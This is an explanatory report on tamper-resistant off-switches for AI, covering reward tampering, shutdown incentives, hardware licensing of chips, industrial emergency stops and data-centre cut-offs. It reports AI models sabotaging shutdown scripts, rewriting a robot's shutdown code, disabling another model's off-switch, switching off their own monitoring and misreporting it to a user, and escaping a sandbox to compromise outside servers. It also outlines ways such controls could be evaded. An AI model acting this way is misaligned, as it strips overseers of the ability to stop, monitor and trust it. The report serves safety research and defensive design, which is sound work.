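# Tamper-resistant off-switches for AI: separate hardware, cryptographic attestation and causal-diagram checks

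## Shutdown channels, reward channels and how they can be tampered with

An off-switch for an AI system is any mechanism that lets people shut the system down. The simplest example is the power supply. An operator can stop a data centre by disconnecting its main and backup power, but this also stops any unrelated computing in the building, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes. In a 1951 radio address quoted in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), Alan Turing imagined keeping thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments".

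*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes several reasons an AI system can be hard to shut down. It may run on many machines at once, it may be doing something, such as driving, that another system has to take over, and it may act to stop people from shutting it down. Work on tamper-resistant off-switches deals mostly with resistance to shutdown, either from the system itself or from the people who hold the machines. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines a measure as "tamper-resistant" if it puts tampering beyond the budget of some relevant attackers but not all of them, and as "tamper-proof" if it defeats every relevant attacker.

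### A robot, a corridor and a button

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) reproduces the problem in a very small system. An agent, meaning a program that chooses actions, moves a robot one cell at a time through a warehouse drawn as a grid. It learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. The agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 50 points for reaching the goal. The episode ends when it reaches the goal or after 100 steps.

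The route to the goal goes through a narrow corridor, where people often need to stop the robot so that it does not collide with other workers. One cell in the corridor represents this off-switch. When the robot enters the cell, there is a 50% chance that it is interrupted. If it is, it stays there until the episode ends and keeps losing a point per step. A button elsewhere in the warehouse disables the interruption, but going to press it makes the robot's route longer.

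In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this grid, a robot that leaves the button alone and isn't interrupted arrives in 8 steps and scores 42. A robot that first presses the button, which disables the off-switch, takes 12 steps and scores 38. An interrupted robot scores −100. Since interruptions happen half the time, a robot that leaves the button alone averages −29, while one that presses it always gets 38. Pressing the button would give the higher average even if the chance of interruption were as low as 3%, because the detour loses only 4 points and an interruption loses 142.

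Nobody told this agent to resist shutdown. Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, and they scored it on a second measure, hidden from the agent, that counts only the episodes without an interruption. But good behaviour on such a test can mislead. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) put language models in the same warehouse, and one model left the switch working only because it mistook the interruption cell for an object to pick up.

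### The two channels from end to end

The shutdown channel is everything that carries a stop decision from a person or authority to the machine that must stop. In the grid, it is one cell and one rule. In a working installation, it starts with a person who notices a problem and decides to act, then runs through a button or typed command, a network, the software that receives the command, and the circuit that cuts the power.

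*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes the shutdown channel as a chain of events. The agent makes a first decision, the human requests a shutdown or does not, the agent decides whether to obey, the system shuts down or keeps running, and the human ends up better or worse off. The paper's example is a highly competent chatbot whose training rewards the time a person spends talking to it. It could shape the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or respond to a request to stop by opening a new chat window. Carey and Everitt separate the decision to obey from the shutdown itself because an obedient agent may already have created other agents that will not stop.

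Unplugging a machine bypasses the agent's second decision, but it doesn't affect the first, and it stops only that machine. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats shutdown as fairly simple while AI systems stay inside data centres, and as much harder once copies run on consumer hardware or on a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), where somebody must first find the machines.

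The reward channel is everything that computes an agent's reward and delivers it, including the sensors and feedback it relies on. The warehouse program simply looks up the robot's cell and returns a number. A physical robot would need sensors to establish where it was, a program to turn their readings into a reward, and a connection to the part that learns. Often there is also a route by which people correct the program. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call the program the implemented reward function, to keep it apart from the one its designers intended, and they divide reward tampering according to where the agent interferes:

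- The agent may influence the function itself. In one of their hypothetical cases, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer substitutes an update of its own, under which the reward is always at its maximum.
- The agent may influence the information that goes into the function. A self-driving car might find a fault in its satellite receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

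Everitt and colleagues exclude from this definition an agent that games a badly chosen reward function without influencing the channel. Sealing the channel would not help in that case, because the channel already delivers the reward its designers specified.

Shutdown and reward channels partly overlap, because a person who corrects an agent's reward function is intervening in its behaviour, much like someone pressing a stop button. An agent that blocks the correction is tampering with its reward.

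### Why interference can pay

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental goal, or a means to reward, as an event that the agent can cause and that raises the reward it observes. Pressing the warehouse button meets both conditions, because the robot can reach the button and pressing it raises the average score from −29 to 38.

An agent can be indifferent to its own survival and still lose reward by being off. This answers an objection, reported by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that a machine has no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of their co-authors: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Leike and colleagues note that an agent can also gain by switching itself off, if shutdown is worth exactly 0 and it expects its future reward to be negative. It has no incentive either way only if it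 expects a future reward of exactly zero.

An agent can learn to block its off-switch by trial and error, without foresight. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes how this can happen. Blocking the operator from the switch makes a trial longer, longer trials earn more reward, and the agent repeats what earned more. Hiding the button does not reliably help, since a capable agent may infer that it exists from other observations. In *Safely interruptible agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) likewise warn that an agent may learn in the long run to disable a "big red button". An agent can also avoid interruption without going near a switch. Suppose a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, but rain forces its owner to shut it down on half of its trips outside. The owner's interruptions change the task by lowering the average reward for going out to 0.5,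 so the robot stays in.

The argument that an agent would interfere with its reward channel is more abstract. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an idealised agent that learns about its goal only from what it observes. Its designers send a large reward when something in the world satisfies them, and the agent has to work out what satisfied them. It could be the state of the world or the sending of the reward itself. Both hypotheses fit every observation, so the agent may settle on the second and take control of the sending. How far this argument applies to a particular trained system is a separate question.

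### Ability, proof and motive

An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and doing so would raise its reward, so removing either condition removes the goal. Separate or tamper-resistant hardware takes away the agent's ability to cause the event, as a wall around the button would in the warehouse. Designers can instead choose an objective that removes the incentive, so that the robot could still reach the button but pressing it would no longer raise its reward. They can check for this incentive on a causal influence diagram, a graph of the agent's decisions, its utility and the variables between them, by looking for a path from an action through the switch to the reward.

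Attestation is a signed report by a machine's hardware of which firmware and software the machine has loaded. It gives somebody outside the building evidence that the robot is running the version with the wall. That matters when whoever relies on the off-switch, such as a regulator or a foreign government, did not install it. The report proves only what the machine loaded, not that the wall is well designed.

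Everitt and colleagues favour work on the agent's motive for tampering. They do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to keep up with increasingly capable agents, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They give no proof or measurement for this, but it explains why hardware has not solved the problem.

Relying on a robot's motive to keep its off-switch working also has weaknesses, which the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows. In the game, a robot can take an action at once, propose it and wait while a human decides whether to switch the robot off, or switch itself off. The action is worth U to the human, and being off is worth 0. The robot wants whatever is good for the human but is unsure of U. If U is +10 or −10 with equal probability, acting at once is worth 0 on average. Waiting is worth 5 on average, because a rational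 human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the robot has a reason to keep its switch working.

That reason depends on how the human decides. If she presses the switch at random, waiting is never better than the best of the other two options. If the robot is certain of U and thinks she may err, it does better to bypass her. The paper's example is a self-driving car carrying a toddler, where the car should not leave the decision to the child.

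### Two kinds of attacker

A threat model describes who might attack a system and with what access and resources. Writing about AI off-switches involves two very different threat models, and a protection against one attacker may be useless against the other.

The first attacker is the AI system. It acts through software: it runs code, sends messages, looks for faults in the programs around it and may persuade people to do things. It has no hands, unless somebody lends it theirs. (*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists publicity campaigns against cooperating with rogue AI systems among its possible measures.)

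The second attacker is a person, company or state that physically holds the chips and wants to keep using them after an authority has ordered a stop. O'Gara and colleagues note that this is unusual for the chip industry, which has mostly worked to protect users from others rather than treat them as possible attackers. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) designs primarily against a secret billion-dollar project outside any government that is trying to unlock 10,000 chips or more. He names a state working openly as the more ambitious case.

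*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes covert adversaries, who will cheat only if they expect to get away with it, from overt ones, who do not mind being discovered. A tamper-evident enclosure, which shows an inspector that somebody has opened it, deters covert adversaries. An overt adversary calls for a tamper-responsive enclosure, which disables the chip before the tampering succeeds.

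| Protection | Against an AI system acting through software | Against someone who holds the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Power cut-off on separate hardware | Works if no software path leads to it and no copy runs elsewhere | No help, since the holder controls the power |
| Firmware that loads only with the manufacturer's signature | Blocks replacement code, but faults in the signed code remain | Physical interference can defeat the signature check |
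| Tamper-evident enclosure | No help | Deters covert adversaries, if inspectors come |
| Tamper-responsive enclosure | No help | Disables the chip when it detects a break-in |
| Chip that needs a current licence | Works unless the AI system can obtain licences | Works while the circuits that check licences resist tampering |
| Objective that gives no motive to interfere | Removes the reason to attack | No help |

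According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), engineers can verify software, firmware and the logical design of a chip after the fact much more easily than they can verify a physical defence.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) assumes an adversary who has full physical control of the host machine, its operating system and its firmware settings, but who cannot forge attestation signatures or compromise the secure storage of keys. The threat model is therefore weaker than "full physical control" suggests, since it does not cover someone who opens the processor and extracts its key.

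### When communication fails

A stop signal is a message that tells a running machine to halt. A dead man's switch halts a machine unless the machine keeps receiving permission to run. Either can stop the machine while communication works. If communication fails, a machine that relies on a stop signal keeps running indefinitely, while one with a dead man's switch halts as soon as its last permission expires.

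An attacker who wants to keep a machine running can defeat a stop signal by cutting the line. Petrie proposes building a dead man's switch into chips, so that they stop unless their permission to run is renewed, because there is no reliable way to send an "off" message to hardware that is shielded, disconnected from the internet and in an unknown place. However, legitimate users' chips also stop when a network fails. Petrie therefore suggests permissions that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback. But a chip can then keep running until its permission expires, even if the authority wants it to stop sooner, so the switch is of little use in an emergency that unfolds in minutes.

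### Signatures, hashes and nonces

Permissions and attestations are messages, and the people who relay them may want to forge them. Three standard cryptographic tools guard against forgery.

A digital signature uses two matching keys, both very large numbers. The holder keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot produce one, and any change to the message makes the check fail. A chip that holds only the public key therefore contains no secret to steal, but its maker must ensure that nobody can replace that key.

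A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and if the function is secure, nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. A machine can therefore report the hash of its software, and a verifier can compare it with the hash of the approved version.

In Petrie's design, the chip generates a random nonce (a number used once), and the party that grants permission signs a reply valid only for that nonce. Without the nonce, an attacker could feed the chip an old permission again, because its signature would still be valid. Petrie supposes a million chips, each with a thousand separate checking circuits, and two permissions a day for each circuit over five years, or about 3.65 trillion permissions in total. The chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches any of those already used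 is around 1 in 10²⁶.

These measures don't protect the private key. A thief who copies it can sign permissions that every chip will accept, and a human or AI can get the same permissions by persuading the key's holder to sign them.

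## Stop circuits that the AI system's own computer cannot reach

The easiest way to stop a program is to send a command to the computer that runs it. But an AI agent that can edit files and run commands on that computer may also be able to edit the software that carries out the stop. Since 2025, researchers have tested how often language models do this, and in 2026 OpenAI reported related failures from its own work. Factories have long dealt with unreliable controllers by using stop circuits that the controllers cannot reach.

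### Shutdown scripts that the model could edit

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, gave language models simple maths problems to solve on a computer. All three work at Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Partway through the problems, the model received a notice that the computer would shut down. The shutdown relied on a script (a short file of commands) that the model could change. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs.

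The team then told the models to "allow yourself to be shut down". Three models, all from OpenAI, still sabotaged the script in some runs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time they had this instruction. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted, with or without the instruction.

Some readers objected that the instructions conflicted, since a model can't finish its problems on a computer that is off. So Schlatter and colleagues tried prompts that made clear which instruction took priority. Models resisted less often, but OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs when its prompt told it to allow shutdown even with the task unfinished.

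Other changes to the prompt had effects the team could not explain. Moving the instruction from the user's message to the developer's, which OpenAI trains its models to prioritize, made resistance more common. Warning the model that it would "never run again" also increased resistance. In a later round of Palisade's tests, a stricter prompt raised Grok 4's rate of resistance from 93% to 97%, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*.

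Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that unclear instructions, rather than a drive to survive, explained much of this. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they built a similar test and read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before it acted. They used a stricter measure than Palisade did, counting anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even a brief look at the files. Each figure below comes from about 1,000 runs.

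| What the model knew | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice arrived | 7% |
| A shutdown notice might come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

When Gemini failed to comply in the second condition, its reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of those failures, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real puzzle. The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. The researchers tested Palisade's clarified prompts and found them less effective than their own, which helps explain why Palisade still saw resistance.

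Google DeepMind does not claim that its wording is a dependable fix, and accepts that resistance might return if the test were changed or run more times. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Google DeepMind concludes only that the test is too sensitive to wording to measure self-preservation, and it regards the behaviour as a real accident risk.

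A commenter on their post replied that a model can recognise that avoiding shutdown is useful and still give more weight to an explicit order. On this view, models follow the clear order today, but nobody can write one for every harmful shortcut a model might find. One of the researchers answered that the results are not evidence of a general tendency to avoid shutdown, because a drive to finish the current task is enough to explain them.

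The dispute is about why the models disabled the script. Nobody disputes that they were able to, and a stop mechanism that depends on the wording of a prompt will sometimes fail because the prompt is badly worded.

A physical button may fail to stop an AI system if its signal passes through software that the model can change. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, Palisade Research gave a language model control of a robot dog and told it to patrol a room. Pressing a red button in the room would shut the dog down at its next action. After seeing a person press it, the model sometimes rewrote the code that handled the shutdown. It prevented the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and in 52 of 100 simulated ones. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made resistance rarer in simulation but did not end it. Ten physical trials are too few to give a reliable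 rate, but they show that the button could fail.

A model may also interfere with another system's off-switch. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had worked well with. A Google DeepMind team had found that models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves when given prompts that didn't stress the importance of the goal. Song, one of the researchers on the new experiments, told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such language.

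### Failures outside shutdown experiments

Disabling a monitor can make a shutdown channel useless, because a person who doesn't know about a problem won't press the button. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases of its AI agents disabling monitoring, both during ordinary internal coding work. On October 3, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol switched off automatic alerts to the security team while repairing a testing system. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agent took an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to silence the alerts.

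Three days later, OpenAI discovered that an agent running GPT-6 Astra had removed its own monitor while moving a program to a new setup, then told the user it had not. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and both read routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. AFP's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off.

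A more serious failure had come to light in July. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reported that OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models, mainly an internal research model, were attempting hacking exercises on virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test and was not running the monitors that check models' written reasoning.

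The models reached the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They did this mainly to find answers to the exercises. They could do it without aiming to avoid shutdown, and OpenAI did not find that to be their aim.

People were slow to stop the agents because they were slow to understand what was happening. An internal team saw some of the activity in late May. In early July, security staff closed a route they knew about and rebuilt the affected service. The agents regained internet access on July 8, the day OpenAI says the rebuild was completed. By July 11 they were running code on Hugging Face's servers. On July 19 an alert led staff to investigate, and they began stopping the test runs. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm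 more than a day before the intrusion into Hugging Face.

OpenAI has since changed its rules for stopping a run. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company eventually aims to make shutdown automatic. But the 30 minutes begin only when an alert reaches somebody, and in July the agents had been on Hugging Face's servers for eight days before an alert did. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, two members of the US House proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" to let homeland security officials order shutdowns (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*).

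The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether AI models could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

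The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Real defenders might have noticed and stopped the attack. Still, the result is a strong reason not to rely on a firewall or a password as the only barrier between a capable model and its off-switch. Hacking skill is much less useful against a circuit that contains no computer and connects to none.

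### Emergency stops

The red button on a factory machine is usually part of such a circuit. In a common hard-wired design, a small current flows through the button to an electromagnet. The magnet holds closed a contactor, a heavy switch that feeds power to the motor. Pressing the button cuts the current, so the magnet releases and a spring opens the contactor. A broken wire, the most likely fault in the circuit, also cuts the current, so it stops the machine instead of disabling its off-switch.

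Two international standards set the main rules. ISO 13850 covers the emergency stop function, and IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), better known as IEC 60204-1, covers machines' electrical equipment. IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories:

- In category 0, the circuit removes power from the motors at once. Eaton, a maker of electrical equipment, describes this as an uncontrolled stop.
- In category 1, the machine keeps its power while it brakes under control, and then loses it.
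- In category 2, the machine stops under control and keeps its power afterwards.

An emergency stop must use category 0 or category 1. Category 2 is unsuitable because the controller could set the machine moving again. Category 1 suits machines that are dangerous to stop abruptly, but it leaves the control system working for a short time after the button is pressed. The final power cut must therefore not depend on that system.

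Under ISO 13850, the emergency stop overrides all other functions of the machine. The button stays down once pressed, and releasing it must not restart the machine. Somebody has to give a separate start command. The restart rule would matter for an AI system because many data-centre programs restart automatically after they fail.

The 1997 edition of IEC 60204-1 allowed only hard-wired electromechanical parts in a category 0 emergency stop, which could not depend on electronic logic or on a command sent over a network. Later editions allow programmable electronics that meet safety standards. The 2016 edition also covers "safe torque off", in which a motor's electronic drive keeps its power supply but can no longer turn the motor. These designs are more flexible, but they add electronics, and sometimes software, that somebody has to check.

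An emergency stop works only if a person is nearby, notices the danger and has time to act. For this reason, Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a supplier's guide, calls it a backup rather than a primary means of reducing risk. The stop can also fail if someone has bypassed the contactor or its contacts have welded together. Designers often put two contactors in series so either one can cut the power.

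### Independent safety controllers

Some dangers develop too fast for a person to react, or where nobody is watching. A chemical plant may therefore have two sets of computers. The process controller runs the plant day to day, adjusting valves and pumps. A separate safety controller has its own sensors, program and valves. If the pressure in a vessel passes a fixed limit, the safety controller cuts the current that holds a fuel valve open, and the valve closes whatever the process controller is doing.

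IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, lets designers treat an ordinary process controller as having no safety role only if the safety system is independent of it. They must also assume that the controller fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. To assume a lower failure rate, they have to build the controller to the safety standard as well. An AI agent running a plant would be in the same position as the controller, so the safety valve could close without anyone having to prove the agent trustworthy.

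The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. For a function that is rarely needed, SIL 1 allows between 1 failure in 10 demands and 1 in 100. Each higher level divides these rates by ten, so SIL 4 allows between 1 failure in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Google DeepMind's 1,000 runs without a failure could not, on their own, establish SIL 3, which requires fewer than 1 failure in 1,000.

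Regular testing greatly affects these numbers. Suppose a single relay develops a hidden dangerous fault once in a million hours on average. If engineers test it every year (8,760 hours), a fault goes unnoticed for half a year on average. The chance that the relay fails when needed is then about 8,760 ÷ 2 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.44%, which is within SIL 2. If they test it only every five years, the chance rises to 2.2%, which is SIL 1, and if they avoid testing it altogether, the chance keeps rising every year.

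Separation matters because shared faults can remove most of the benefit of a second device. If two devices each fail 1 time in 1,000 and their failures are independent, they fail together 1 time in a million. If 5% of the failures come from a shared cause, such as a common power supply or the same software error, they fail together about 1 time in 20,000.

These calculations cover random faults, not deliberate attacks. An attacker who finds a single condition under which a safety function fails can cause that condition deliberately, so a high SIL does not establish resistance to a hostile AI system. IEC 61508 has separate requirements for design errors, and its 2010 edition calls for designers to consider deliberate interference where they can reasonably foresee it.

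A safety controller also needs something to measure. A sensor can check pressure against a known safe limit, but no instrument gives a comparable reading for an AI agent that is pursuing the wrong goal. Electricity use and network traffic can be measured, but an agent doing harm may use no more of either than one doing its job. The monitors of written reasoning that OpenAI is extending come closer to what is needed, but they are software, and in October two agents had enough access to weaken the monitoring around them.

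### Watchdog timers and one-way links

A watchdog timer is a counter that runs down towards zero unless the program it supervises resets it at regular intervals. If the resets stop because the program has crashed or got stuck, the counter reaches zero and a circuit restarts the computer or switches its outputs to a safe state. IEC 61508 rates a watchdog more highly if it has its own clock and a time window. With a time window, the watchdog also reacts to resets that come too early, which can happen when a program is stuck in a fast loop.

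A watchdog timer works only if a failing program stops sending resets, as a crashed program does. An AI agent that runs perfectly while doing something harmful will keep sending them, and so will one that has learned what the timer is for. Unlike a dead man's switch, a watchdog gets its signal from the machine it monitors rather than from an outside authority. Many watchdogs also restart the computer, whereas an off-switch should keep it off.

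A one-way data link, or data diode, lets information leave a network without letting anything back in. The usual design is an optical fibre with a light source at the sending end and only a light detector at the receiving end, so software there cannot send a reply over the fibre. A plant can use such a link to pass readings from its safety controller to the office network without letting anyone in the office send commands back through it.

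The protection a one-way link gives depends on its direction. If it carries data out of the safety system, an outside attacker cannot use it to get in. If it carries data from an AI system to a monitor, the AI system cannot read the monitor's replies, but it can still send false readings or data that exploits a fault in the monitor's software. The sender also gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so the link suits repeated readings better than single urgent ones. The link only helps if there is no other connection, and a maintenance laptop plugged into both networks would bypass it. Engineers have mathematically proved isolation for some software, but such proofs do not cover unrecorded cables.

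### Triton

In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers, Triconex devices made by Schneider Electric, were meant to shut the plant down safely if a process became dangerous. The malware, now known as Triton, could reprogram them. An attacker who disabled the safety functions and then disturbed the process could have caused an explosion or a release of toxic gas.

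The safety controllers were separate from the process controllers, but not completely. The security company FireEye, which investigated, reported in December 2017 that the attackers had gained remote access to the workstation engineers used to program the safety controllers. The controllers also had a physical key switch to prevent reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. Blocking remote access to the workstation or locking the key switch might have stopped the attack.

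The plant shut down because some of the controllers detected a mismatch in their own programs and went into their safe state, which led the owner to investigate. FireEye thought the attackers had caused this by accident while still developing their attack. In an indictment unsealed in 2022, US prosecutors charged an employee of a Russian government research institute and said there had been two emergency shutdowns. The plant was protected partly by controllers designed to halt the process when they detect a fault, and partly by the attackers' mistakes.

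FireEye advised plants to keep programming workstations off other networks, to leave the key in the programming position only during planned work, and to use one-way links for data leaving the safety system. All three measures were available before the attack. An AI off-switch with a separate controller could fail in the same way if engineers update that controller from an ordinary office computer.

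### Cutting off a data centre

A power cut-off for a data centre works like a very large category 0 stop. A person operates a switch, breakers open, and every processor behind them loses power. This stops any AI system in the building, whatever its software is doing, as long as the breakers disconnect every power source. If only the public supply is cut, the data centre's batteries take over at once and its generators start soon afterwards, so the processors keep running until the batteries and fuel run out.

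The US National Electrical Code provides for a cut-off of this kind in computer rooms that use the special wiring rules of its Article 645. It disconnects the room's electronic equipment, battery supplies and dedicated air conditioning. The rule is mainly for fires, when firefighters need to know that the equipment has no power. It was not written for an AI system that might resist being shut down.

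A cut-off is out of an AI system's reach only if no software path leads to it. In modern data centres, operators can control many of the power units, battery systems and breakers over a network. Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart or reinstall the server remotely and keeps running on standby power while the server is off. Shutting a server down through this controller stops the main processors, but anyone who takes over the management network can turn them on again. A hand-operated breaker upstream of the server also cuts the standby power.

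The model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, remain on disk after the power is cut, so anyone who restores the power can run the model again. After the July incident, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights in addition to stopping its runs. An abrupt cut also loses any data the computers had not yet saved, which gives operators a reason to hesitate.

A network cut-off is less drastic. Staff unplug or switch off the building's outside connections, and the computers inside keep running. The AI system can no longer reach outside computers, send its weights elsewhere or serve users, but it can still compute and affect anything on the internal network. For the cut-off to work, staff must also know about every connection. In July, OpenAI's test computers had no direct internet access, but the models reached the internet through an internal service for installing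 software. OpenAI has since built controls meant to keep the computers isolated even if an attacker takes over one such service.

An operator who cuts the network first may also lose the means to monitor an AI system or send it a stop command, and will need someone on site who can reach the breakers. Facebook's engineers had a similar problem in October 2021, when a faulty maintenance command disconnected the company's data centres from the internet for about six hours. They lost the remote tools they would normally have used to fix it, and some had to travel to the buildings.

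Neither kind of cut-off works outside the building. If OpenAI had cut the power on July 12, its models would have stopped, but any programs they had left on Hugging Face's servers would have kept running. A copy of the model would be a larger problem. Schlatter and colleagues cite tests from May 2025 in which agents could rent cloud computers and copy model weights out of weakly protected systems, but could not reliably keep such copies running for long. Those tests predate the models that broke into Zero Energy. A power cut-off cannot stop copies on machines that nobody can find. One proposal for that case is chips that stop working without a current licence.

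An AI system may also be hard to switch off because people depend on it. Stopping an experiment mainly means delay and expense for its developer. OpenAI paused part of its training after the July incident, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, at what it called significant cost. An AI system that drives vehicles or answers emergency calls is more like a machine that needs a category 1 stop, because something else has to take over before the power is cut. If its operators have not arranged and tested a replacement, they may be unwilling to use the cut-off even if it works perfectly.

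## Chips that stop working without a current licence

A smuggled AI chip may end up in a shielded room with no internet connection, at an address no authority knows, where a stop signal cannot reliably reach it. Published designs for off-switches inside chips therefore use a dead man's switch, which stops the chip unless the owner keeps obtaining permission from the party that issues it (the authoriser). Hiding the chip then doesn't help the owner keep using it.

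Researchers call this scheme offline licensing. O'Gara and colleagues describe three parts. A licence is a signed message that permits a certain amount of work, a meter counts the work, and a throttling action slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. The meter could count arithmetic operations, clock cycles, energy or data moved to memory. The chip can stay disconnected most of the time, and its owner can carry the licences in by hand.

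Intel already sells licences, under the name Intel On Demand, that unlock extra functions on some of its processors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme from RAND, a US research organisation, that would cut an unlicensed AI chip to 1% of its normal performance. Intel's licences show that licensing a chip's functions is practical. They are much weaker evidence that such locks are secure, since few of Intel's customers would spend large sums on breaking them.

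### One security block, step by step

Petrie's 2025 design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block controls a simple piece of logic that the chip cannot work without. In Petrie's simplest example, this logic is a switch that sends data left if the data's address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. When the switch stops, data no longer reaches the correct place and the chip's results are useless.

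Each block stores a usage allowance, the number of operations it may still perform:

1. When the chip powers on, the allowance is zero and the controlled logic does not run.
2. The block generates a nonce, here a 128-bit random number. The randomness comes from a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose output keeps switching with slightly irregular timing.
3. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner passes them to the authoriser.
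4. If the authoriser approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for each nonce and returns the licences.
5. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring, and checks that the licence matches its nonce. If both checks succeed, it adds the licensed amount to the allowance.
6. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts its logic until another valid licence arrives.

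The owner may control everything outside the blocks, including the software that carries the messages, and still gain nothing by altering a licence.

The allowance counts operations rather than hours, so a chip that stands idle with its power on keeps its allowance. An authority that stops issuing licences can therefore limit how much more work a chip does, but cannot be sure when the chip will do that work. Switching the chip off wipes the allowance, so even legitimate owners need new licences after every restart.

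### The size of the blocks and the odds of a repeated nonce

The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of each block. Petrie chose ECDSA, a widely used signature method, for which engineers have built circuits with just under 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate, that comes to about 36,000 transistors, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100 chip.

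Petrie states that each chip has 1,000 blocks, which gives a chance of about 1 in 10²⁶ that a new nonce matches an old one. His own figure of 1 in 10²⁵ fits 10,000 blocks per chip. The conclusion is the same either way, because even at the higher chance, someone who could make a block generate a billion nonces every second for a year would have about 1 chance in 300 million of a match.

That calculation assumes the nonces are random. A faulty or manipulated generator could repeat nonces far more often, so Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness.

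The number of blocks also affects how much data leaves the data centre. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of nonces per request, close to the 16 kilobytes that 1,000 blocks would produce. Ten thousand blocks would produce 160 kilobytes. Operators who keep their data centres disconnected from the outside for security may object to sending out even these small amounts, because somebody could hide secrets in the random-looking nonces.

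### Why thousands of blocks favour the defender

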